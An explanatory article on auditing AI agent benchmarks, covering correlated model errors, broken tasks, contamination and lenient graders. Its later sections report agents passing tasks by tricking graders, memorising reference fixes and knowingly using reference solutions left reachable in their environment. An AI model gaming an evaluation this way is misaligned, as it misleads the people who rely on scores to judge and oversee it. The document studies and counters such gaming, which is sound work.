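Highly accurate models can still make correlated errors. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Together, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones provided more independent information, but those three leading models still had the most accurate majority vote on the same test.

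Running one model repeatedly helps even less. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), the error correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models provided about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows mathematically that adding more equally correlated models does not necessarily reduce the error rate of a combined answer to zero.

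On a benchmark of Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. A reviewer who looked only at the majority's answers would also miss what a well-informed minority had noticed.

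Studies of correlated errors usually treat the answer key as correct, which can exaggerate how often models make the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on MMLU and found that when two models both failed a question, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often. But when the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. A model that scores 88% disagrees with the key on 12% of the questions, so if 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, they could account for as much as half of its apparent errors.

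### When models agree with a wrong key

A model that has learned a wrong answer from the benchmark will match the key, so its answers won't reveal the fault. Gema and colleagues found signs of this in MMLU's law and formal logic questions. Models matched the key on faulty questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. Someone who knew the subject but had not seen the key should have matched it less often on the faulty questions.

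A model can also learn a dataset's labelling patterns without memorising individual answers. ImageNet photographs labelled "desktop computer" usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, so a model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the key about 30% of the time. Beyer and colleagues found that two leading models matched it 71% of the time, apparently because they had learned which object ImageNet's labels tend to name. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models reproduced wrong labels more often than smaller ones, so a panel of the largest models is not always the best at finding these errors.

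Models' agreement with the answer key is weak evidence that the key is right. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) defends its answers partly by arguing that, if one were wrong, at least one leading model would have given a different answer. But a language model wrote those answers, so the models tested may share its mistakes.

Known errors in an answer key can help detect contamination. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) does this for speech recognition. A panel of models finds words in the official transcripts that do not match the recordings. Human annotators had also marked 93% of the edits that the panel flagged. If another model writes the transcript's incorrect word instead of the spoken one, it has probably been fitted too closely to the benchmark.

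### Comparing what agents produce

The answer key for an agent task may be a reference patch, a set of tests or a target database state. Agents rarely produce identical work, even when they all solve the task, so comparing the text of their patches would miss most agreement.

The same problem occurs even with short answers. In one PHYBench question, the key was √6P/18 and the model answered P/(3√6). The two are equal, but the grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model no credit. Ansari and colleagues attribute 40 of the 56 PHYBench failures they examined to the grader.

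We have to compare agents by what their work does. In the pylint task, for example, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`. Suppose four agents fail the task with four differently written patches. We can run each patched program on the example in the issue and compare the diagrams. If all four produce the diagram the user asked for, the agents agree on the behaviour and differ only in the name of a function, which is good evidence against the tests.

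Other tasks need a comparison of final states. Suppose an agent has to remove duplicate customers from a database. The reference solution keeps each customer's oldest record, but agents built on three different models all keep the newest. Their databases may differ in row order and timestamps, so the comparison should cover only which records remain. The instruction may not specify which record to keep. Or it may say "keep the original record", and all three agents may have followed a common programming habit instead.

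The choice of inputs also matters, since two patches can behave identically on ordinary inputs even when only one handles an empty file correctly. The most useful inputs are those on which the agents' work and the reference solution produce different results, because these show exactly what is in dispute.

An agent task has far more possible outcomes than a four-option question, so two agents are less likely to reach the same wrong result by chance. If they do, the results probably have a common cause, which could be a gap in the instruction or a habit the models share. Repeated runs of one model do little to separate these explanations, because they repeat that model's habits. Agreement between agents from different developers is better evidence of a gap, though their models can also share habits. A reviewer has to read the instruction to see whether it supports the agents' result or the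 reference solution's.

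## Whether a task that no strong agent solves is broken

When several agents reach the same result, a reviewer can compare that result with the instruction. Often, though, every agent fails and there is no shared result to compare. The scores are then all zero and have no variance, so correlation statistics cannot rank the task either. In these cases, evaluators tend to rely on the rule of thumb that a task no strong agent ever solves is probably broken.

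Anthropic writes in its guide to agent evaluations that, for frontier models, a 0% pass rate over many attempts, such as 100, is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". The guide includes no data to support "most often". Anthropic recommends rechecking the instruction and the graders, so it treats a 0% pass rate as a reason to inspect the task, not as proof that it is broken.

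### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose an agent solves a task in a share p of its runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest solve rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 64 runs, 0.05^(1/64) is about 0.954, so the limit is about 4.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

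| Runs, all failed | Highest plausible solve rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to damage caused by agents and gives higher limits, 36.9% for 8 runs and 20.6% for 16. They are higher because the paper uses two-sided intervals, which allow only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

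A few failures are therefore weak evidence that a task is broken. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, notes that a task with a 10% solve rate has a 43% chance of producing eight failures in a row. The study's baseline agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Two modified versions of the agent then ran each of those 83 tasks eight more times in total, and solved seven of them at least once. The study attributes these passes to luck, because an unmodified agent with low solve rates would have produced about as many. The other 76 tasks had 16 failures each, but even that is weak evidence that they are broken, because the agents used a small model and a stronger one might solve them easily.

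An agent can fail all 64 runs of a sound task that it can occasionally solve. If its true solve rate is 2%, this will happen 27% of the time.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Anthropic notes that runs are not independent when they fail because of the same limitation in the environment, such as too little memory. Sixty-four failures on a machine that is too small should therefore count as one observation about the machine. The page *SWE-bench Verified*, which describes how the research organisation Epoch AI runs that benchmark, lists 16 tasks that Epoch AI leaves out because they do not run reliably on its infrastructure. Agents had solved 11 of them at least once in another set of runs.

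Finally, the limit applies only to one model in one scaffold. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with one scaffold and 94.9% with another on a revised version of CORE-Bench, which has agents reproduce the results of published research code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments whose rules agents have to discover. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. A second scaffold is therefore worth trying before blaming a task for repeated failures.

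### Why the same zero means more on an old benchmark

A 4.6% limit on the solve rate is not a 4.6% chance that the task is sound. To find out how likely an unsolved task is to be broken, we also need to know how often the agent fails sound tasks. Bayes' rule combines the two:

chance that an unsolved task is broken = b × z / (b × z + (1 − b) × s)

Here b is the share of tasks that are broken, z is the share of broken tasks that the agent never passes, and s is the share of sound tasks that it never passes.

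Two hypothetical benchmarks each have 500 tasks, 50 of which are broken. On both, the agent fails every attempt at 60% of the broken tasks. It passes some of the others because their graders are too lax or because it guesses an unstated requirement. The first benchmark is old, and the agent can do nearly everything in it, so it fails every attempt at only 2% of the sound tasks. The second is new and hard, and the agent fails every attempt at 40% of the sound tasks.

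| | Old benchmark | New, hard benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken tasks with no passes | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Sound tasks with no passes | 9 of 450 | 180 of 450 |
| All tasks with no passes | 39 | 210 |
| Share of these that are broken | 77% | 14% |

A reviewer who opens an unsolved task on the old benchmark will usually find a fault. Unsolved tasks on the new benchmark are broken little more often than its tasks overall, 10% of which are broken.

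The result also depends on b. New benchmarks probably contain more broken tasks, because fewer people have used them. If a quarter of the new benchmark's tasks were broken, 33% of its unsolved tasks would be broken. If maintainers had repaired an old benchmark until only 1% of its tasks were broken, 23% of its unsolved tasks would be broken.

More runs make it less likely that an unsolved task is a sound one that the agent solves occasionally. A task with a 10% solve rate has only about a 0.1% chance of showing no passes after 64 runs. But sound tasks that are beyond the agent's ability will still show no passes however many runs there are, and a hard benchmark has many of those.

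In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) tested the rule on Terminal-Bench 3, a new, hard benchmark. They studied its production records, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. On 125 tasks, no agent had passed honestly. The team ran each of these through a series of checks and assigned it to the first category that fitted.

| Category | Tasks |
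| --- | --- |
| The author's reference solution fails | 14 |
| Infrastructure errors caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents can pass only by getting around the grader | 4 |
| The reference solution passed every time anyone ran it | 78 |
| Too little evidence to decide | 21 |

The first three rows add up to 26 tasks, so 21% of the unsolved tasks had a known problem. If all 21 undecided tasks were also faulty, the share would be 38%. These figures therefore don't support Anthropic's "most often", although the true share could be higher than 38%. The 78 tasks in the fourth row are there because each has one accepted solution, and the pylint task would have been put there for the same reason. For 53 of the 78, the evidence is a single run of the reference solution.

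ARC-AGI-3 is an even clearer exception to the rule. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored below 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The early models failed because they lacked the ability. An evaluator who had thrown out the unsolved environments would have deleted almost the entire benchmark.

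On older benchmarks, faults in the task more often cause the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found unclear instructions, tasks with random results that were impossible to reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed these faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic made both changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

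Nadgir and colleagues found 15 task errors in the hardest version of CORE-Bench, and shortcuts in 20 of its 45 tasks. They say these problems would have been hard to find earlier, because weaker agents did not get far enough to run into them. When agents fail nearly every task, failure doesn't distinguish a broken task from a working one.

Dan and colleagues compared results on 27 SWE-Bench Pro tasks before and after repairing the instructions. Before the repairs, every agent configuration they tried failed 18 of the tasks. Afterwards, all the frontier systems they tested solved 15 of the tasks, so agents could evidently solve these once the instructions were complete. But the team chose the tasks because they were faulty, so the comparison doesn't show what share of all unsolved tasks is broken. Some of the models may also have seen the original fixes in training.

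### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

The best-known evidence for the rule comes from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, which was already an old benchmark at the time. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks.

OpenAI first ran o3, one of its earlier reasoning models, 64 times on the benchmark. o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every fault they reported. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had material faults in their tests or descriptions. It judged that these faults made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person.

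| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| The tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The pylint task belongs in the first row. OpenAI's example for the second row comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A SymPy developer fixed three problems with the function `nthroot_mod` in a single change. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, in which the function misses a root equal to zero, but the hidden tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

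OpenAI's 59.4% fault rate is for 138 tasks that it selected because o3 failed to solve them consistently, which includes tasks that o3 solved in some of its 64 runs. People often cite the figure as if it applied to tasks that no agent can solve. OpenAI does not say how many passes counted as consistent or how many of the 138 tasks o3 never solved. The fault rate among the never-solved tasks could be higher than 59.4%, but OpenAI does not report it.

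Broken tasks often have some passing runs, so a looser criterion than zero passes makes sense. Of the 27 SWE-Bench Pro tasks with repaired instructions, nine had at least one pass before the repair, so flagging only tasks with zero passes would have missed a third of them. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also used a language model to sort 555 rejected Terminal-Bench 3 task proposals by the main reason for rejection. The average solve rate was 17% for ambiguous or incomplete tasks, 18% for broken or unpredictable ones, and 41% for tasks with graders that agents could cheat.

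The audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, so the 82 faulty tasks are a minimum. They make up 16.4% of the benchmark, already well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Without a sample of the other 362 tasks, we cannot calculate the recall of OpenAI's criterion. If 5% of them were broken, there would be 18 more broken tasks, and the criterion would have caught 82% of all broken tasks. If 20% were broken, it would have caught only 53%. Tasks whose tests accept incomplete work are especially likely to be among the unexamined ones.

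### Passes on tasks that should be almost impossible

The auditors also noticed that GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, had solved 31 of the tasks they considered almost impossible. One of these tasks concerns Django, a Python library for building websites. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2", and its solution included the parameter. OpenAI concluded that the model had learned about Django's release notes in training.

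To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's description, reference solution and tests, and could use 15 turns to try different ways of getting the other model to reveal what it had memorized. One judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself.

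- GPT-5.2-Chat produced the exact fix for one Django task from a short piece of the description.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in another project and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash repeated details of a task's description and its fix after receiving only the task's identification number.

These replies show that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but not that a model relied on its memory in any particular run. The GPT-5.2 transcript is better evidence that a model did so, because the recalled parameter appears in the reasoning that led to the pass.

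Later scores suggest that passes on faulty tasks became common. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 93.9%, or about 469 tasks. Even if it solved all 418 other tasks, it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty ones in a typical trial. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the unstated requirements from each project's conventions. Some of the faults may also have been less serious than the reviewers thought.

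Anthropic examined the first possibility in the system card for Mythos Preview, the report it published alongside the model. A Claude-based auditor estimated how likely it was that each solution came from memory, based on signs such as distinctive comments copied from the reference solution. Anthropic then removed the suspect tasks and recalculated the scores. A cautious setting removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, and the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

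That reasonably answers whether Mythos Preview is a better programmer than its predecessor, but not how it passed the 82 faulty tasks. Anthropic notes that the scores are consistent with the model having memorised some of the harder suspect tasks. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the reference solution and reproduced its exact helper functions.

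A pass therefore doesn't show that a task is sound, and maintainers who stop investigating once some model succeeds will leave broken tasks in place. Maintainers can check for faults like the one in the pylint task by renaming `get_annotation` in both the tests and the reference solution, then rerunning the agents that passed. This change wouldn't make a sound task harder. If the agents now fail on the import, they had passed only because they knew or guessed the old name. None of these audits reports using this check.

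When it published the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. By then, the best models passed 80.3% of all SWE-Bench Pro tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones, partly because some tests were too lax.

### Signs that a task is hard or broken

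A reviewer can't tell from a zero or a pass alone whether a task is broken, so they have to look at how the agents failed. Some signs are quick to check.

**Failure before work begins** suggests a problem with the environment. On one Terminal-Bench 3 task, pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 runs ended in infrastructure errors before the agent had done any substantial work. On another, iron-codex, agents failed 33 times, but infrastructure errors were not the main cause, and a typical failed run produced about 275,000 tokens. Both tasks have a 0% solve rate, but only the iron-codex runs are evidence of what agents can do.

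The absence of this sign proves little. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, 93% of the failed runs in one set ended with the agent submitting a patch that the tests rejected, and only 0.4% ran out of time. A long attempt doesn't show that the task is sound either, because agents keep trying when they are stuck, whatever the reason. When Dan and colleagues tested three models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one.

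**Different agents failing the same check** is more suspicious than each failing a different one. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026), an essay based on experience with Terminal-Bench, calls it "usually fishy" when several agents arrive at the same wrong answer. It seems reasonable to extend this to test results. On the SymPy task, we would expect careful agents to pass the tests for the described problem and fail the same tests for the other two problems. On a hard but sound task, agents are more likely to go wrong in different places.

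The exception is a sound task with one very difficult step, which could stop every agent at the same point. The reviewer can check whether the instruction states the requirement that the agents failed. If it does, the difficulty may be real. Bercovich also suggests comparing the failures with what the task's author said would be difficult. If the author designed the task around a difficult scheduling problem, but every run fails because the agent wrote a dollar sign in front of an amount, the task is measuring whether agents guess the right format.

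**Partial progress** shows that at least part of the task works. An agent that completes four of five stages must have had a usable environment and understood much of the instruction. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several components, which would make such progress visible in the scores.

A sound task can also have no passes because agents rarely get through every stage. Suppose agents reach the first stage in 20% of runs, go from there to the second in 20%, and complete the last in 5% of the runs that get that far. The solve rate is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.2%, so 64 runs would produce no passes 88% of the time. An evaluator could test the last stage by starting agents from a saved copy of the second. If they sometimes finish from there, the task is hard but possible. If they never do, the last stage needs checking, because it can be impossible even when the earlier stages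 work.

**A hint that makes a hard task easy** suggests that the instruction was missing something. Bercovich recommends temporarily adding the suggested method or the disputed detail to the instruction and rerunning the agents. If a single fact turns a very hard task into a very easy one, the task mainly tested whether agents knew that fact. Every configuration had failed the SWE-Bench Pro task with the unstated ".app" rule, but all five systems in the comparison passed once the instruction stated it. If a well-guided agent still fails, the grader is the most likely cause.

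A hint that gives away the whole solution would also make a sound task easy, so the size of the hint matters. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose adding information in small, predetermined steps while keeping the model, scaffold and limits fixed, but they have not yet run that experiment. Bercovich co-wrote that study, so the two sources are not independent.

A later model's legitimate solution is the strongest evidence that a task was hard rather than impossible. A solution is legitimate if the agent worked from information in the instruction and the environment, without remembering the fix or tricking the grader. Passes on the four Terminal-Bench 3 tasks that agents could pass only by getting around the grader would not count, nor would GPT-5.2's pass on the Django task. At least one system solved each of the 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, which Dan and colleagues take as independent confirmation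 that all of them are solvable. However, they acknowledge that their precautions stop agents from looking up the original fixes but not from remembering them.

Evaluators can have a person attempt the task instead of waiting for a better model. Tests with people showed that the ARC-AGI-3 environments were solvable while AI models were still failing nearly all of them. The reviewer should check how the person or agent solved the task. An agent that works from the instruction alone may pass by guessing the name of a function, which leaves the task broken for every agent that guesses differently.

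## What passes by weak agents and very short runs reveal

Reviewers who start from failures, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, have little reason to check tasks that agents pass. A task can therefore stay in a benchmark for years even if its grader accepts unfinished work or its environment contains a copy of the answer.

An agent that does nothing, guesses, or stops after a fraction of the usual steps has probably not done the work. If it passes, the grader may be too lenient or the answer may have leaked. The item-total correlation may not reveal a lenient grader, because it turns negative when weak agents pass and strong agents fail, and a lenient grader tends to pass both.

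A broken task's solve rate may not stand out in a list either. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a broken build left the grader for the overfull-hbox task without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. Buchanan and colleagues report a solve rate of 53.3% before the repair and 36.7% after it.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up the Agentic Benchmark Checklist after studying 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of faults. The checklist rests on two conditions:

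- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task.

Suppose a task tests whether an agent can convert an invoice total to euros. If the converted total also appears in a file name, an agent that can't convert currencies can still find the right answer, so the task lacks task validity. If the grader accepts any number with a euro sign, the task lacks outcome validity.

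Several items on the checklist concern passes that come too easily. Answers should be hard to guess, and a grader should not accept a reply that lists every possible answer. Developers should also look into odd results in trial runs and publish the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing.

Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites. In trial runs, agents passed the check for one kind of attack every time. The team traced this to a flaw in the environment that made the check too easy to pass. Success rates fell by 10% after they fixed it.

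They also assessed ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. Only GAIA had published a result for anything like a trivial agent, which was a search engine.

Many of the checklist scores rely on what developers wrote about their own benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified received full marks for correct reference solutions and solvable tasks because its tasks come from real issues that programmers fixed. OpenAI later found material faults in 82 of those tasks. Zhu and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence than the scores.

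### The agent that did nothing

The best known of these experiments used τ-bench, a customer service benchmark from the software company Sierra. A language model plays the customer, while the agent follows a written policy and uses tools to look up and change records. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, in some tasks, checks the agent's replies for particular text.

Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should check the booking and refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty response also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Zhu and colleagues found that this agent passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, it beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%. An agent that output all the data passed 40% of the airline tasks and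 9.6% of the retail tasks.

Agents can still fail these tasks by making a change the policy forbids, so the tasks do measure something. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and DeepSeek R1 passed five (10%). The do-nothing agent's 38% equals 19 tasks, so DeepSeek R1 must have failed at least 14 that it could have passed by doing nothing. But a pass doesn't show that an agent understood the policy. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks, and as few as eight of those may have required any action.

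Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, released in March 2026, has since fixed wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks and tightened the grading. Many of the changes came from outside audits, including one by Amazon, and from contributors such as Anthropic. The documentation page *tau3 bench*, for the evaluation program EvalScope, reports more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. Researchers at Princeton instead dropped faulty tasks, keeping only 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. Their page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes faults such as wrong answer keys and keys that contradicted the policy.

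*Veritas* audited 146 airline and banking tasks after Sierra's fixes and found that doing nothing still earned full marks on 23 of them. All 23 are airline tasks, and they make up nearly half of the roughly 49 in the audit. One possible reason for the increase is that some corrected answer keys now require a refusal where the old ones required a change.

Sierra's grader can also check whether the agent made the expected tool calls, but that check doesn't count toward the score on these 23 tasks. If it did, an agent would at least have to open the booking before refusing. But the grader might then fail an agent that found the same information another way.

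### How quickly guesses add up

Suppose a task asks which of ten servers caused an outage. An agent that picks one at random has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that it passes at least once in ten runs is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

Tasks that can be passed by guessing are a problem because some evaluators use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k runs passes. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, each with a 10% chance of being passed by guessing, an agent that only guessed would solve about 50 with one run per task and appear to solve about 326 with ten.

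One pass is therefore poor evidence that an agent can do a task with a short list of possible answers, or that the task can be done at all. Luck alone would produce three or more passes in ten runs 7% of the time, or on about 35 of the 500 tasks, and four or more 1.3% of the time.

Repeated runs help to distinguish guessing from a fault in the grader, because a weak agent is unlikely to pass a task every time by guessing. The guesser has a one in ten billion chance of passing all ten runs of a task. But Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent would pass the same 38% of airline tasks on every run, because it always does the same thing and the grader accepts it.

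### Setting a floor

A floor is the score that agents can reach without the ability being tested. Evaluators can estimate it by running several trivial agents:

- **One that does nothing.** The evaluator starts the environment and runs the grader immediately, so this test needs no model.
- **One that hands back what it received.** *ArchEval v0.5* (2026), a benchmark of computer chip design, found final submissions identical to the starter file that came with the task.
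- **One that claims to have finished.** It gives the required reply but changes nothing in the environment.
- **One that guesses.** It submits a random answer in the right format.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. The do-nothing agent passes 12. The agent that hands back the supplied files passes the same 12 and four more. The agent that claims to have finished adds none. Another 40 tasks each have ten possible answers, so the guesser passes four of them on average. The floor is (16 + 4) / 200 = 10%.

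An agent that scores 12% on this benchmark has shown very little. An agent that scores 45% has passed 90 tasks, and even if these include all 16 that the first two trivial agents passed, it has passed 74 of the other 184, or 40%. Reviewers should inspect those 16 tasks first. For the 40 tasks with ten options, they can compare each agent's passes with the four expected from guessing.

The floor is not a minimum score, since real agents can do worse by acting wrongly, as DeepSeek R1 did on the airline tasks.

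Evaluators should measure the floor on their own systems. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that τ-bench's grader writes the reference solution into the database to work out the expected result, then leaves it there. This doesn't affect Sierra's own software, which uses the first result and doesn't read the database again. Chen's software graded each run again after the session ended, so it compared the reference solution with itself and reported a success rate of 94.3%. When Chen replayed the agents' actions on a clean database, the rate fell to 65.5% and a different agent ranked first. A do-nothing run would have exposed the error, and Chen now includes one in the standard checks.

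Some developers require a score of zero when the agent does nothing, as *TerminalWorld* does with its idle trial run. *Anchor* (2026), which generates tasks for business software, ran the grader on 300 untouched environments, and none of them passed.

### Weak tests that trivial agents do not expose

A grader can reject an empty submission and still accept a poor one. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found such gaps by having GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task set that partly overlaps with Verified. They ran these tests on the reference solution and on agents' patches that had already passed. When a patch and the reference solution behaved differently, two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

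One task requires a curve-fitting function that can handle missing data. The original test removed values from both columns at once, so one agent's patch passed even though it crashed when only one column had gaps.

Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with insufficient tests, including 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those 26 tasks, and the new tests showed that 92 of them (16%) were wrong. Most agents had apparently solved the task even though the original tests would have accepted an incomplete solution. The method can detect insufficient tests only if some agent has submitted a wrong patch that passes them, so 26 is a minimum.

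Across both sets, 345 wrong patches had counted as passes. Weak tests were one cause, and errors in the program that read the test logs were another. Correcting those errors exposed 79 wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified.

*Veritas* examined the graders directly. In its audit of Agents' Last Exam, a second model challenged each suspected defect and rejected it if there was any doubt. The researchers then ran counterexamples for some of the remaining suspected defects.

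| Stage | Suspected defects |
| --- | --- |
| Listed by the first model | 723 |
| Survived the second model | 158 |
| Tested by running the grader | 70 |
| Confirmed | 36 |

Of the 70 tests, 36 confirmed the suspected defect, two contradicted it, 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution did not earn full marks on the researchers' system, and one failed to run. The confirmed defects were in 27 of the 82 tasks. If every suspected defect that remained after the second model's review were real, 62 tasks would be faulty. The true number is probably between 27 and 62, since nearly all the tests with a clear result confirmed the defect.

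The second model did most of the filtering. It rejected 83% of the discarded findings because the behaviour was intended or the first model had exaggerated its severity. Only 4% involved misread code or invented numbers, so the first model was better at reading code than at judging whether a gap mattered.

Lenient graders were the most common problem, accounting for 91 of the 158 surviving suspicions. Another 29 concerned graders that were too strict, and 19 concerned a missing check, which usually makes a grader too lenient as well. For example, one grader compared totals but never checked the individual records behind them.

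For Terminal-Bench 4.0, *Veritas* used a method that did not involve the second model. It damaged the finished work of each reference solution, for example by changing a number or cutting off the end of a file, and also ran shortened versions of the solution. It could test only 33 of the 66 tasks because the others did not run properly on its system.

The tests for all 33 tasks the researchers could test rejected a run that did nothing. They accepted 44 of the 133 altered versions, but 34 of these still met every requirement. The other ten were false passes, and they came from six tasks. That is 18% of the 33 tasks, twice the rate of 6 in 66. The 18% is a minimum, because the changes were generic and did not target weaknesses in particular tests.

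This method is much better at finding lenient graders than strict ones. If a grader wrongly rejected a reference solution, the researchers excluded the task as a setup failure. The Terminal-Bench result therefore doesn't show that lenient graders are more common there than strict ones.

### Runs that end too soon

If an agent finds a copy of the answer, it may finish a long task in a few steps. Evaluators can look for such runs by setting a minimum plausible length. They should base this minimum on successful runs only, because failed runs are usually longer, as on SWE-Bench Pro V2. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs also vary more in length. On SWE-bench Verified, failed runs with the OpenHands scaffold were 82.5% longer than successful ones. Each scaffold also needs its own minimum, since SWE-agent usually takes two to three times as many steps as OpenHands.

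Suppose 18 runs of one task all used the same scaffold:

| Result | Steps in each run |
| --- | --- |
| Passed | 3, 19, 22, 24, 26, 27, 29, 31, 34, 38, 46 |
| Failed | 41, 52, 58, 63, 77, 90, 120 |

One simple rule is to flag any pass whose step count is more than two standard deviations below the average. The passing runs average 27.2 steps with a standard deviation of 11.1, so the threshold is about 5 steps. The three-step run falls below it, so a reviewer reads that transcript.

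If we include the failed runs, the average rises to 44.4 and the standard deviation to 28.6. The threshold becomes −13 steps, so it cannot flag any run.

The rule also fails if most agents find the leak. If nine of the 11 passes took three steps, a three-step run would be normal. Reviewers can instead compare the number of steps in each pass with the author's estimate of the work involved, or with the number taken on similar tasks.

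A run can also be long even though the agent found the answer early. *FORT-Searcher* (2026), a paper on search agents, points out that an agent may spend many steps checking an answer after finding it. The paper therefore records when the answer first appears in the agent's own text and when it first appears in the material the agent retrieved.

### Leaks that only capable agents find

A capable agent may search the environment for a reference solution, which a trivial agent won't do. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had language models review 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if the agent did not really solve the task. They call an unearned pass a violation only if the transcript shows how the agent got around the task, that it did so knowingly, and that this affected the grade or was meant to.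 Other unearned passes may be wrong or incomplete work that a weak grader accepted.

On the first version of SWE-Bench Pro, the team compared Anthropic's models on tasks that all of them had passed. Violations rose from 24% of these tasks for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. The most common problem was a reference solution that the agent could reach in its environment. In later comparisons, the rate was 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra, so more capable models do not always exploit leaks more often. The runs also differed in their settings, including internet access.

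Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 of the runs and agreed on whether the pass was earned in 34 of them. Their kappa was only 0.25, partly because nearly all the runs fell into one category. The models matched the human labels on all 31 runs where the researchers agreed on the exact category, but this leaves out the hardest cases.

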